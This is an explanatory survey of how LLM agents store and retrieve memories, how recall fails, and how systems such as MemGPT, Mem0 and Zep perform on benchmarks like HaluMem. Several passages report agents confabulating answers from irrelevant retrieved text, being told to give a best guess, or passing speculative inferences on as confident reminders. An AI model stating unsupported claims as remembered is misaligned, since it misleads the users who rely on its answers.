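# Retrieval-based memory in language-model agents and what an agent should do when recall fails

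## What an agent's memory is and the ways recall can fail

A language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, don't change during ordinary use. During a conversation, the model works from the text in its context window, which holds the instructions, the messages so far, and any documents added by the user or the surrounding software. When a new session opens with a fresh window, the model has no record of the previous session. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, therefore calls the bare model a "stateless text generator".

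Pasting the whole history back in every time works only while the history is short, even though context windows have grown from tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to over a million. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: enough sessions will overflow any window, the computation needed to process a prompt grows with the square of its length, and models tend to lose facts in the middle of a long text. Summarising the older history saves room but loses detail. Du imagines an instruction from day one, never to call the production database directly, that is still there after the first round of compression but gone by the third.

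So developers keep records outside the model, in a memory store that persists between sessions, and give an agent the means to search it. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes out a request (search the store, run this code), software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Du writes the loop as two equations:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

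M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

At step t, the model π chooses an action a from the current input x, its goals g, and whatever the read function R finds in memory M. The function U then updates the memory from its old state, the input, the action, the feedback o and any reward r. Neither step changes the model's weights. External memory therefore affects behaviour only through retrieval, a point *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) also makes. A record that R misses has no effect on the action chosen at that step.

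### From a remark to an answer

Suppose a user mentions, during a conversation about train tickets, that Saturday's hike is off because Priya has hurt her knee. Two days later, in a new session, the user asks, "Why did we call off the hike?" For the agent to answer correctly from memory, four steps have to succeed.

The write step decides what to save and in what form. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compares three common methods. Software can store the raw conversation in chunks of three turns, a language model can extract separate facts from it, or a model can compress the whole session into one paragraph, which may leave out a remark about a hike to make room for the train tickets. The paper's prompt for extracting facts includes the warning that "missing a fact means it's lost forever". Another prompt then has the model compare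 each new fact with similar old ones and either add it, update an old record or do nothing. If the store already holds "The user is hiking on Saturday" and the user cancels the hike, the model should update that record. Adding a new one would leave two records that contradict each other, and doing nothing would lose the cancellation.

The index step makes the record findable. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) compares an index to a library's catalogue. The usual method passes each record through an embedding model, which turns the text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding (384 numbers in one common small model). Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions.

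At the retrieval step, software turns the question into an embedding too, scores every record against it and copies the highest-scoring few into the context. The model often decides when this happens. *Evaluating Memanto on DolphinBench for AI Agents* (2026) describes Memanto, a memory system that gives the agent one tool called *remember* and another called *recall*, and lets the agent decide when to use each. If the agent never calls *recall*, it gets nothing from the store.

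Last comes the answer step. The answering model reads the question along with the retrieved records and writes a reply.

Omri and colleagues count seven stages where this account has four, mostly because they divide the same work more finely. The only stage they add is maintenance, which means merging, correcting and deleting records over time. They find it weak or absent in many current systems.

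Retrieval-based memory follows the same pattern as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which splits documents into chunks, embeds and indexes them, and adds the chunks closest to a question to the prompt. According to Omri and colleagues, an agent's memory differs because the collection changes. A RAG system typically searches documents prepared in advance, whereas an agent searches records that were created from its own past conversations and may be rewritten after later ones. In both cases, retrieval uses much less text than putting the whole collection in the prompt. When Terranova, Ross and Birch (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering*, gave GPT-4o mini entire long conversations, each question used about 23,000 tokens. Retrieving only the ten closest utterances reduced that to about 650.

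### A toy store of four records

The standard measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by both lists' lengths. The maximum score is 1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

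Keyword search, usually with the BM25 formula, scores a record by how often it contains the words of the query. The query "Why did we call off the hike?" retrieves the hike record because both contain "hike". "Why did we scrap the walk?" shares no useful word with that record and may well retrieve one about walking boots. Embedding search handles paraphrase better, but Yuan and colleagues note that it can miss a record that contains the exact term. Some systems run both searches and have a language model rerank the combined results.

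Here is a store with four records and invented similarity scores for three questions.

| Record | "Why did we call off the hike?" | "Am I free on Saturday?" | "What did the dentist tell me?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user cancelled Saturday's hike; Priya hurt her knee. | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 2. The user bought new walking boots. | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 3. The user prefers morning meetings. | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
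| 4. The user's sister is allergic to penicillin. | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Top-k retrieval returns the k highest-scoring records. With k = 2, the first question returns record 1 and the record about the boots, which does no harm. The dentist question returns the records about the sister's allergy and the hike, even though the store holds nothing about a dentist, because the procedure only ranks records and doesn't check whether they are relevant. Embedding search therefore returns something whenever the store holds at least one record, and adding a reranker that passes on the best k candidates doesn't change this. Keyword search can return nothing if no record shares a word with the query, but this seldom happens in a large store.

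I would count recall as failed whenever a search leaves the model without the evidence it needs, whatever the search returned. A failed recall usually looks like a short list of weak matches.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) deliberately created such failures by removing the passages that answer a question from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The agents had an ordinary search tool, which still returned its top few results. Of the agents' wrong answers, 65% copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage in those results. Agents can easily make the same mistake with personal records. Terranova and colleagues point out that the unanswerable questions in LoCoMo, a test set of long synthetic conversations, often resemble something a speaker did say, so retrieval fills the context with similar passages that don't answer the question.

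A score threshold is the natural fix. The store in *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) drops every record whose cosine similarity is below 0.3, so it may return fewer records than it has room for. Memanto uses a cut-off of 0.1 on a different scale, with a limit of 50 records. Its cut-off removes only records that the scoring system labels irrelevant. In the toy store, a threshold of 0.3 still returns the penicillin record for the dentist question. Raising it to 0.4 correctly returns nothing for that question, but also removes the hike record from the Saturday question, where the user needs to hear about the cancellation. No single cut-off gets both right, because the useless record scores 0.38, higher than the useful one at 0.36.

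*Keep It InMind* (2026) traces this problem to retrieval's assumption that a score computed from the query alone can find any record the answer needs. The search selects records before the language model, the only component with general knowledge of the world, sees any of them. The assumption is harmless when the question names the hike, but it fails when the record is connected to the question through something the question doesn't mention.

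### What "nothing found" can mean

If the threshold is strict enough, the dentist question returns an empty list. The user may never have seen a dentist, or the write step may have kept only the train tickets from a conversation in which the user described the appointment at length. The context window is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from it which one happened.

Recall can also fail when the record exists but the search misses it. In *Memory in the Loop* (2026), agents saved a set of constraints and later read them back through a tool that returned eight records. The store kept every fact, but the agents had saved some constraints up to four times in different words, and the copies took up places among the eight results. The median read held only four distinct constraints, and no run recovered a constraint that its read had cut off. A poor query can also miss the record.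 Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" when the relevant record is a log from two sessions ago that shares little wording with the question. Yuan and colleagues call both unsaved and unreturned facts retrieval failure. That makes sense from the answering model's side, since it lacks the fact either way, but a developer needs to fix the two problems differently and measure the loss at each step separately.

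The search may also not have run as intended. A malformed filter, a wrong user identifier or a timeout can each produce an empty list if the software handles errors carelessly. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, gives the example of an agent that assumes a facility has zero capacity because its database timed out. Song proposes labeling every required piece of evidence as resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. An empty match means the search ran correctly and found no record, while a lookup error means it did not run as intended. Song presents this as an engineering method and does not support it with a controlled experiment, but the labels are easy to add, since software that receives a timeout can report it as one. They help less when nothing reports the fault. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes stale search indexes that still return text after it has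 stopped being useful.

Finally, the record may be gone, perhaps because a user asked for its deletion, or it may be out of date. If the write step never applied the cancellation, the store still holds "The user is hiking on Saturday", and the search returns a strong match that leads to a wrong answer. Zep, a memory system that *Deep Research* covers, guards against outdated records by recording when each fact became valid and when it stopped being valid.

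"No" is the right answer only in the first of these cases, when the event never happened. Whether an empty result can support that answer depends on how completely the store covers the subject.

### Confabulation and abstention

The word "confabulation" comes from neurology. Sergei Korsakoff described patients with severe memory loss who gave false accounts of their past and believed them, which later clinicians called confabulation. In *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, Kopelman (2023) describes a 61-year-old man who said he had been in hospital for two days when he had been there for about ten weeks. The man also explained his brother's supposed long absence by saying he had moved abroad, although the brother was visiting every week.

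Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, reject the old explanation that such patients fill gaps in memory to avoid embarrassment. They argue that confabulating patients do not fill every gap. When asked what they did on 13 March 1985, these patients tend to reply "I don't know", as healthy people do. But Kopelman's patient confabulated more than expected on questions of this kind, as an earlier patient had. Two cases are not enough to restore the old theory, but they suggest that patients differ in how they respond to a gap.

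For language models, the more common word is "hallucination", which covers almost any fluent output that is false or unfaithful to its source. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and that language models don't perceive. They think confabulation, a false memory produced without intent to deceive, is a closer analogy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed when the model answers the same question again.

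That definition is too narrow for an agent with a memory store. Suppose the agent reads the penicillin record and tells the user, "Your dentist told you to avoid penicillin." The agent might say this on every run, and it might even be true, but it would still have no basis. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, allows for true confabulations in people, because on his account the confabulator lacks the right causal link to the past event. A similar definition suits an agent, which confabulates when it states as remembered or established something that no record or context supports.

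The alternative is to abstain, which Song defines as withholding a conclusion or action because the required evidence is missing, stale or contradictory, and saying so. He distinguishes this from asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request and from passing the decision to a responsible person. For example, an agent whose search returns an empty list can abstain by saying "I have no record of a dentist appointment." The empty list does not by itself support the claim that the user hasn't been to the dentist.

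Judging whether memory stores make agents more truthful requires evidence about how often recall fails, what models do when it fails, and what they should do instead.

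## How MemGPT and later systems store and search an agent's memories

In 2023 a long chat could fill a language model's context window. GPT-4 launched with room for about 8,000 tokens, which *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) estimates is roughly 140 messages. The system it describes adapts paging, the process by which an operating system moves data between a small, fast main memory and a much larger disk so that programs can run as if the main memory were bigger than it is. MemGPT treats the context window as main memory and a database as the disk, and the language model itself requests the moves by writing function calls.

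MemGPT (Packer et al.) divides the context window into three parts. The system instructions, which never change, explain the memory functions. The working context is a fixed-size block of text for key facts about the user, which the model can edit only through a function call. The third part is a queue of recent messages that begins with a running summary of older ones that no longer fit.

MemGPT keeps two databases outside the model's context window, recall storage and archival storage. Software called the queue manager saves each message to recall storage as it arrives. Archival storage holds longer texts, either documents that a developer loads or notes that the model saves.

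When the window is about 70% full, the queue manager inserts a warning so the model can save what it will need later. When the window is full, it removes around half of the queued messages and has the model update the summary to cover them. The removed messages remain in recall storage word for word, so the write step can't lose the remark about Priya's knee. But if the summary leaves the remark out, nothing in the window shows the model that there is anything to search for.

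### One question, call by call

Take the question about the hike again, and suppose the conversation about train tickets has already left the window.

1. The user asks, "Why did we call off the hike?" The queue manager adds the message to the queue, saves a copy in recall storage and runs the model on the whole window.
2. The model finds nothing about a hike in the working context, so it writes a call to *conversation_search* with the query "hike". It also sets a flag, *request_heartbeat*, which asks the software to run the model again as soon as the result is in.
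3. The software checks the call, searches recall storage and returns the first page of results, which the queue manager adds to the end of the queue. If the call fails, the model receives the error text instead.
4. The model runs again. If the message about Priya's knee is on the page, the model answers without setting the flag, and the software waits for the user's next message.
5. If the page holds only messages about boots and routes, the model has to ask for the next page or try another query.

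The software doesn't make the model keep searching after a poor first page of results. When Packer and colleagues had MemGPT answer 50 questions from a store of Wikipedia documents, the right document often ranked below the first dozen results. MemGPT could have paged down to it but often stopped early, even though they had told it to keep searching and that the answer "will ALWAYS be in your archival memory". That instruction is reasonable in a test where the store always contains the answer, but in a real store it would be false for every question the store doesn't cover.

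Packer and colleagues' conversation test also favoured answering over abstaining. A model wrote questions that only someone who had taken part in earlier chats could answer, such as where two friends had lunch the time they went surfing (Taco Bell). GPT-4 got 32.1% right when it had only a summary of the earlier chats, and 92.5% with MemGPT. But the summary version was told to reply "NO ANSWER" if it lacked the information, while MemGPT was told to reply with "a best guess". Every question had an answer, and the grader marked "I don't remember" as wrong, the same as a false memory, so there was no penalty for guessing. A blind guess would rarely be right, so most of the gain probably comes from searching the messages. However, the test doesn't measure how often MemGPT makes something up when the messages don't contain the answer.

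In another test, Packer and colleagues made 140 pairs of random identifiers in which looking up one identifier gives another, which may itself lead to a third. The model had to follow each chain to its end, which it could recognize when a search for the latest identifier returned only the pair it had just come from. GPT-4 with all the pairs in its prompt fell to 0% accuracy by three levels of nesting, while GPT-4 with MemGPT kept its accuracy through all four levels. The lack of further results was good evidence that a chain had ended because the store held every pair and an exact search for an identifier would find any pair containing it, but a store of personal memories rarely meets either condition.

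### How Generative Agents scores a memory

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model. Before a character acts, the software searches its memories and puts the results in the prompt, without waiting for the model to ask. It ranks the memories by a sum of three numbers:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

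Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory, so it falls by half a percent an hour. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each memory when the software saves it. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. Since the three have different ranges, the software rescales each of them across all the memories, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

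scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The table applies this rule to the toy memory store and the question "What did the dentist tell me?", which none of the stored memories answers. The similarities come from the earlier table, and the hours and importance ratings are invented. Each arrow points from the raw value to the scaled one.

| Record | Hours | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
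|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hike cancelled | 48 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.22 → 0.41 | 1.71 |
| 2. Walking boots | 200 | 0.37 → 0.28 | 2 → 0 | 0.11 → 0 | 0.28 |
| 3. Morning meetings | 10 | 0.95 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.19 → 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 4. Penicillin allergy | 400 | 0.13 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.38 → 1 | 2.00 |

The hike record's scaled relevance is (0.22 − 0.11) / (0.38 − 0.11), or 0.41, and its three scaled values add up to 1.71. The penicillin record comes first with 2.00.

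The rescaling hides how poor that match is, because the best match always gets a relevance of 1, whether its similarity is 0.38, as here, or 0.81, as for the question about the hike. With the same hours and ratings, the hike record scores 2.30 on its own question, which isn't much more than the penicillin record gets on a question about a dentist. A cut-off on this score would therefore work even worse than one on the raw similarity. Park and colleagues don't use a cut-off, and the software takes memories from the top of the ranking until the prompt is full.

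That suits a simulation, where a character has to act whatever it remembers. Even so, Park and colleagues list failing to retrieve relevant memories and embellishing them with invented details among the most common errors. Two or three times a game day, the software also has the model draw general conclusions from recent records, for example that a character is dedicated to his research, and stores them with the observations. Each conclusion links to the records behind it, so a developer can check it, but the search ranks it like any other memory.

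### Facts, notes, dates and files

MemGPT saves every message and selects the relevant ones when it searches. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that selects facts before saving them. After each exchange, a model (GPT-4o mini in the paper's tests) reads the two newest messages together with a summary of the conversation and ten earlier messages, and writes out the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the software finds the ten most similar facts in the store. The model can then ADD the fact, UPDATE an old one or change nothing, as in the method Yuan and colleagues tested. It can also DELETE an old fact that the new one contradicts.

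This scheme can lose information when facts contradict each other. Suppose the store holds "The user is hiking on Saturday" and the model extracts "Saturday's hike is off". In Chhikara and colleagues' published algorithm, a contradiction leads to DELETE, which removes the old fact without adding the new one. The outdated plan is gone, but the store has no record of the cancellation, so a search for why the hike was off finds nothing. If the model also extracts "Priya hurt her knee" and adds it as a separate fact, the store keeps the reason but not its connection to the hike. The model chooses the operation, however, so it may well choose UPDATE and avoid the problem. A second version of Mem0 stores facts as a graph, in which Alice and San Francisco might be two points joined by the relation "lives in". When a relation goes out of date, this version marks it as invalid instead of deleting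 it.

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original words and adds to them. Its design is based on the Zettelkasten, a card-index method in which each card holds one idea and refers to related cards. Each note contains the message and its time, and a language model adds keywords, tags and a one-sentence description. The embedding covers all of this text except the time, so a question can match a note through words that the user never used. For example, "Why did we scrap the walk?" might find the note about the hike if the model had tagged it with "walking".

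When a new note comes in, the software finds its nearest neighbours. The model decides which of them to link to the new note and whether to rewrite their keywords, tags and descriptions to reflect it. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code makes two model calls to write a note and none to retrieve one. Retrieval is an embedding search that also follows the links between notes.

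Xu and colleagues tested A-MEM on LoCoMo and scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On questions that combine information from several sessions, GPT-4o mini scored 45.9 with A-MEM and 18.4 with the entire conversation in its prompt. On questions designed to have no answer, it scored lower with A-MEM (50.0) than with the entire conversation (69.2). GPT-4o showed the same pattern, while two small Qwen models did better with A-MEM on both kinds of question. The GPT results may reflect the problem that Terranova and colleagues noticed with the unanswerable questions, since the search filled the prompt with 40 similar notes, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

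Zep's engine, Graphiti, is designed to handle facts that stop being true. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes how it stores raw messages, along with the people, things and facts extracted from them and summaries of related clusters. For each fact, Graphiti stores the dates when it became valid and stopped being valid, and the dates when the database recorded and retired it. If a user moves from Leeds to York in March but first mentions it in April, Graphiti can represent both that the user lived in York in March and that the database had no record of the move until April. It can also retrieve where the user lived in February, the example that *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives.

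A memory system that stores dates also has to use them when it searches and pass them to the answering model. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time when it searches. The developers behind *post-graph-rag* (2026), another memory system with dated facts, tested the effect of giving the answering model the validity times. They ran the same questions over the same graph with and without those times, using LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. Including the times raised accuracy by 38.4 percentage points on questions about the order or timing of events, and by 16.3 points on questions about facts that had changed. The developers were testing their own product, but because they changed only one setting, the result is more informative than a comparison between rival systems.

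A search limited by date can also return nothing. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) includes a "time-travel" search, which searches the store as it stood at a past date. It returned no records for two of ten questions about timing. The paper counts both results as correctly empty and leaves them out of the score, which is therefore three of eight, or 37.5%. Counting them as misses would give 30%. An ordinary search of the current store, which always had something to return, found the right record for five of the ten.

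A record can also exist before a search can find it. When Chhikara and colleagues added memories to Zep and searched immediately, the results often failed to answer their questions. The same searches worked considerably better several hours later. They develop a competing product and tested a version from 2025, so this is weak evidence about Zep today. But any system that extracts and indexes memories in the background can have the same delay, during which an agent can miss something the user said a minute ago.

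An agent can also store memories in plain text files, without embeddings or scores. Anthropic's memory tool gives Claude a directory of files and commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete them. Viewing the directory returns a list of files and their sizes, two levels deep, and Claude then opens the ones that look useful. Finding a memory therefore depends on sensible file names and on Claude opening the right file, though it can read everything if the directory is small. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that the memory tool together with context editing, which clears old material out of the context window, improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 39% over the baseline. Context editing alone improved it by 29%, so the memory tool accounted for the smaller part of the gain.

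### Injected memories and searches on demand

MemGPT and Anthropic's memory tool retrieve memories only when the model requests them. Generative Agents and A-MEM automatically retrieve memories for every step or question and add them to the prompt. Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 the same way.

Injection supplies memories even when the model would fail to search for them. But it adds text to every prompt, useful or not, and the model can't rephrase a query that returns poor results. The model may also be unable to tell when the memories it receives are poor matches that merely ranked highest.

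A model that searches on demand can retry a failed search, but it must first infer that the store might hold something relevant. The question "Why did we call off the hike?" clearly calls for a search, but the request "Find us somewhere for lunch near the trailhead on Saturday" does not, even though the store records that the hike was cancelled. MemGPT partly solves this problem by always keeping its working context in the prompt, which helps only if the model wrote the cancellation there.

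In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Meta give the decision to a second model. They study single long tasks, where an agent may find that a command fails and then try almost the same command twenty steps later. The failure may still be in the context window, but it no longer affects what the agent does. They call this "behavioral state decay".

Their memory agent monitors the agent that does the work, called the action agent. Each time it runs, it reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own memory bank. One section of the bank holds stable facts, such as requirements and file paths, and another records what the action agent has tried and how it turned out. A third section, which the action agent never sees, tracks progress and open risks. The memory agent first saves or deletes entries. It then either writes a short reminder, which the software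 adds to the action agent's next prompt, or writes nothing.

In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, although the booking system listed him as a regular member. Without the memory agent, the action agent paid compensation based on his claim. When the memory agent reminded it to rely on the verified record, the action agent did not pay.

Wu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent on two benchmarks, with either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.6 as the action agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line tasks, Sonnet 4.5 rose from 37.6% to 45.9%, a gain of seven tasks out of 85, and Opus 4.6 gained two tasks. On τ²-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company, Sonnet 4.5 rose from 55.0% to 61.8% and Opus 4.6 from 66.2% to 68.7%.

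They then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. Converted from their percentages into tasks passed on τ²-Bench, with Sonnet 4.5 as the action agent, the results are:

| Version | Airline (of 50) | Retail (of 114) | Telecom (of 114) | Total (of 278) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 34 | 56 | 63 | 153 |
| Full design, may stay silent | 39 | 65 | 66 | 170 |
| Must send a reminder every time | 36 | 67 | 68 | 171 |
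| Reminders without a memory bank | 31 | 62 | 76 | 169 |
| Whole bank shown at every step | 37 | 60 | 66 | 163 |
| Mem0, ten best matches | 34 | 68 | 67 | 169 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that selective silence works best, because the full design, which can stay silent, has the highest average when the three domains are weighted equally. Its lead over the version that always gives reminders depends on three airline tasks, and that version passed one more task in total. Each task ran once, and the full design passed 170 tasks in this comparison but 172 in the paper's main results, so gaps of one or two tasks mean little.

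The result without a memory bank is a bigger problem for the paper's argument. With no stored memories, having Opus 4.6 read the recent messages and comment on them raised the total from 153 to 169, nearly as much as the full design did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a stronger model review Sonnet's work. The results do support the narrower claim that showing an agent its entire memory at every step helps less than showing it only selected memories.

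The memory agent can also introduce errors. Wu and colleagues found that it sometimes stated a speculative inference too confidently, so the action agent received a guess as a reminder. The memory agent's skill also affects performance. When they used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, as the memory agent on a separate set of command-line tasks, the average reward fell from 0.709 without memory to 0.693, then rose to 0.734 after they trained the model.

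### What the model receives on a miss

Suppose a user asks each of these systems about the dentist and the store holds nothing on the subject.

| System | How memories reach the model | What it receives on a miss, and any instruction for that case |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | Software injects them before each action | The highest-scoring memories, however weak |
| MemGPT | The model searches | From archival storage, pages of weak matches. Test instructions: give a best guess (conversation) or keep searching (documents) |
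| Mem0 | Software injects them with the question | Similar facts. The graph version returns only relations above a threshold when it matches the whole question, so it may add none. No instruction for missing evidence |
| A-MEM | Software injects them | The 10 to 50 nearest notes |
| Bitemporal store, time-travel search | Software searches as of a past date | An empty list, if no record fits |
| Anthropic's memory tool | The model opens files | Whatever text the developer's software returns, such as a "file not found" error |
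| Meta's memory agent | A second model decides | No reminder, and an unchanged prompt |

Graphiti combines embedding search, keyword search and links between facts, so without a cut-off it would return weak matches too.

Weak matches are most harmful when the prompt pressures the model to answer. In their prompt for Mem0, Chhikara and colleagues ask for a specific answer of no more than about five words, based only on evidence in the memories, but they don't specify what to say when the memories contain no evidence. A model that has just read the penicillin record could reply "Avoid penicillin", which is short and specific but irrelevant to a question about a dentist. They couldn't have detected this error in their evaluation because they excluded LoCoMo's unanswerable questions for lack of reference answers.

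Explicit messages are better, though they can also mislead. Anthropic's documentation recommends certain return texts for the memory tool but leaves the wording to the developer, since Claude reads whatever the software sends back. In an example from the developer documentation (Tessl hosts a copy), the software answers a request for a missing file with "Error: File not found" and the path. If the model asked for *dentist.txt*, it has learned only that no file has that name, and the appointment may still be in *health.txt*. It would be sensible for the model to check the directory listing, which would show that second file, before telling the user anything.

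Silence from Meta's memory agent is even less informative. The bank may hold nothing relevant, the fact may already be visible in the recent messages, or the memory agent may have misjudged what matters. The action agent sees the same unchanged prompt in all three cases. It made no search, so it has no failure to report, and it will continue the task as if there were nothing to remember.

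## Where memories are lost, as measured by HaluMem and a study on LoCoMo

If an agent can't recall dentist's advice that a user mentioned earlier, either the agent never saved the advice or its search failed to return it. Two rates measure these losses separately. Write recall is the share of relevant facts that the agent saves, and retrieval recall is the share of those saved facts that a search returns. Suppose later questions depend on 100 facts a user mentioned. If the agent saves 80 of them and searches return 60 of those 80, write recall is 80% and retrieval recall is 75%. The answering model receives 60% of the facts, which is the product of the two rates.

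Most memory benchmarks score only the final answers, so a system that saves 60 of 100 facts and retrieves all 60 gets the same score as one that saves all 100 but retrieves only 60.

### How much the write step saves

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) score the write step on its own in *HaluMem*. Their benchmark, also called HaluMem, contains simulated conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users. They generated a persona for each user, then a series of events such as a promotion or a change of taste, and then dialogues based on both. Each dialogue has a list of memory points. Most are facts that a memory system should save, but some are false details that it should ignore. The benchmark has 14,948 memory points and 3,467 questions that test what a system can do with them. Eight annotators checked about half the sessions in the shorter version and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

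After each session, software collects the records that the memory system has just made, and GPT-4o compares them with the list. This gives three scores:

write recall = facts saved correctly / facts the system should have saved

accuracy = total score of the saved records / number of saved records

false-memory resistance = false details ignored / false details planted

To measure accuracy, GPT-4o scores whether each record is factual. A false detail is one the assistant mentions and the user doesn't confirm. For example, if the assistant says "since your dentist told you to avoid sugar" and the user moves on without comment, the system should not save that advice.

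Each system then retrieves records for each question, usually the 20 closest, and GPT-4o answers from them. An answer is correct, wrong (including fabricated) or omitted, which means that GPT-4o left the question unanswered because the memories were missing. These are the results on the shorter version, HaluMem-Medium, in percent:

| System | Write recall | Accuracy | False-memory resistance | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Omitted answers |
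|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 67.2 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Mem0, graph version | 43.3 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 54.7 | 19.3 | 26.1 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 54.1 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 55.5 | 21.9 | 22.6 |

Zep has no function that returns all the records from one session, so Chen and colleagues couldn't score what it extracts. Every system they could score except MemOS saved less than half of what it should have, so an empty search result is weak evidence that the user never mentioned something. The systems were better at saving important facts, though. When Chen and colleagues weighted the facts by importance, Mem0's write recall rose to 65.0%.

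No system's records scored above 62% for accuracy. Chen and colleagues read this as a high proportion of hallucinations, which may be too harsh. They designed the extraction task to penalise irrelevant records as well as fabricated ones, so true but trivial records may also have lowered the scores. For Mem0, the 10,556 records that matched a listed fact scored 86.3%, which leaves an average of about 14% for the other 5,735, and it would be surprising if nearly all of those were false.

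False-memory resistance means little without write recall, because a store that saved nothing would get a perfect score. Memobase left out 80.8% of the false details, but also most of the true ones. MemOS saved the most facts and also the most false details.

Losses at the first write carry over into later updates. HaluMem includes 3,122 facts that change, such as a user's health getting worse. Mem0 updated 25.5% of them correctly and missed 74.0%, while MemOS updated 62.1% and Zep 47.3%. Systems rarely made a wrong update (under 2% for every system), but Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't reassuring, because usually the store didn't hold the old fact and there was nothing to update.

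### What happened when the history grew

HaluMem-Long has the same facts and questions, but Chen and colleagues added unrelated exchanges about general knowledge and mathematics until each user's history grew from 160,000 tokens to about a million. Mem0's write recall fell from 42.9% to 3.2%, and the number of records it saved fell from 16,291 to 2,433. MemOS's write recall rose from 74.1% to 81.9%. Supermemory also saved more of the listed facts (53.0%), but it saved so much other material that its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 29.7%. Most of the added exchanges were ordinary factual questions and answers, so this drop supports the suspicion that the accuracy score partly measures relevance.

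The irrelevant text may not fully explain Mem0's collapse. Mem0 spent a quarter as long writing memories for the longer version as for the shorter one, even though the longer version has almost 80% more turns. Chen and colleagues attribute the time saved to the smaller number of memories. But with such a large speedup, Mem0 may have skipped some of the input, and they don't report checking for that.

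With Mem0's store nearly empty, GPT-4o's correct answers fell from 53.0% to 28.1%. Omissions rose from 27.8% to 54.6%, while wrong answers fell slightly, from 19.2% to 17.3%. The model mostly left questions unanswered and did not make up more answers. With the graph version of Mem0, wrong answers rose slightly, from 19.3% to 21.8%.

With only 3.2% of the facts in the store, 28.1% of the answers were still correct. Most of these were probably responses to the 828 questions (24%) that ask about details no conversation mentioned. The right response to those is that the information isn't there, which is easy to give when the store is nearly empty.

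GPT-4o both wrote the answers and judged them. Several of the paper's authors also work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS. They tried to configure the systems consistently, but the ranking needs independent confirmation.

### Why extraction misses things

Part of the loss depends on how much text the model reads at a time. *MemForest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about another memory system, checked whether the facts extracted from long sessions covered the passages needed to answer questions. They covered every passage when the model read two turns at a time, but only 55% when it read a whole session in one pass. Extraction was also faster with smaller pieces because the calls, though more numerous, were short and could run in parallel.

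The choice of model also affects which facts are stored. Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-12B extracted facts at about the same rate per user turn, but 69.7% of Qwen's facts came from the assistant's turns, compared with 11.8% of Gemma's. On questions about what the assistant had said, MemForest scored 83.9% with Qwen and 46.4% with Gemma. Three systems that kept the raw dialogue scored at least 89% on these questions with either model, so Gemma could answer them when it had the text. An agent relying on the facts Gemma extracted might remember that the user asked for a dentist but not which one it recommended.

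### Records that go beyond their source

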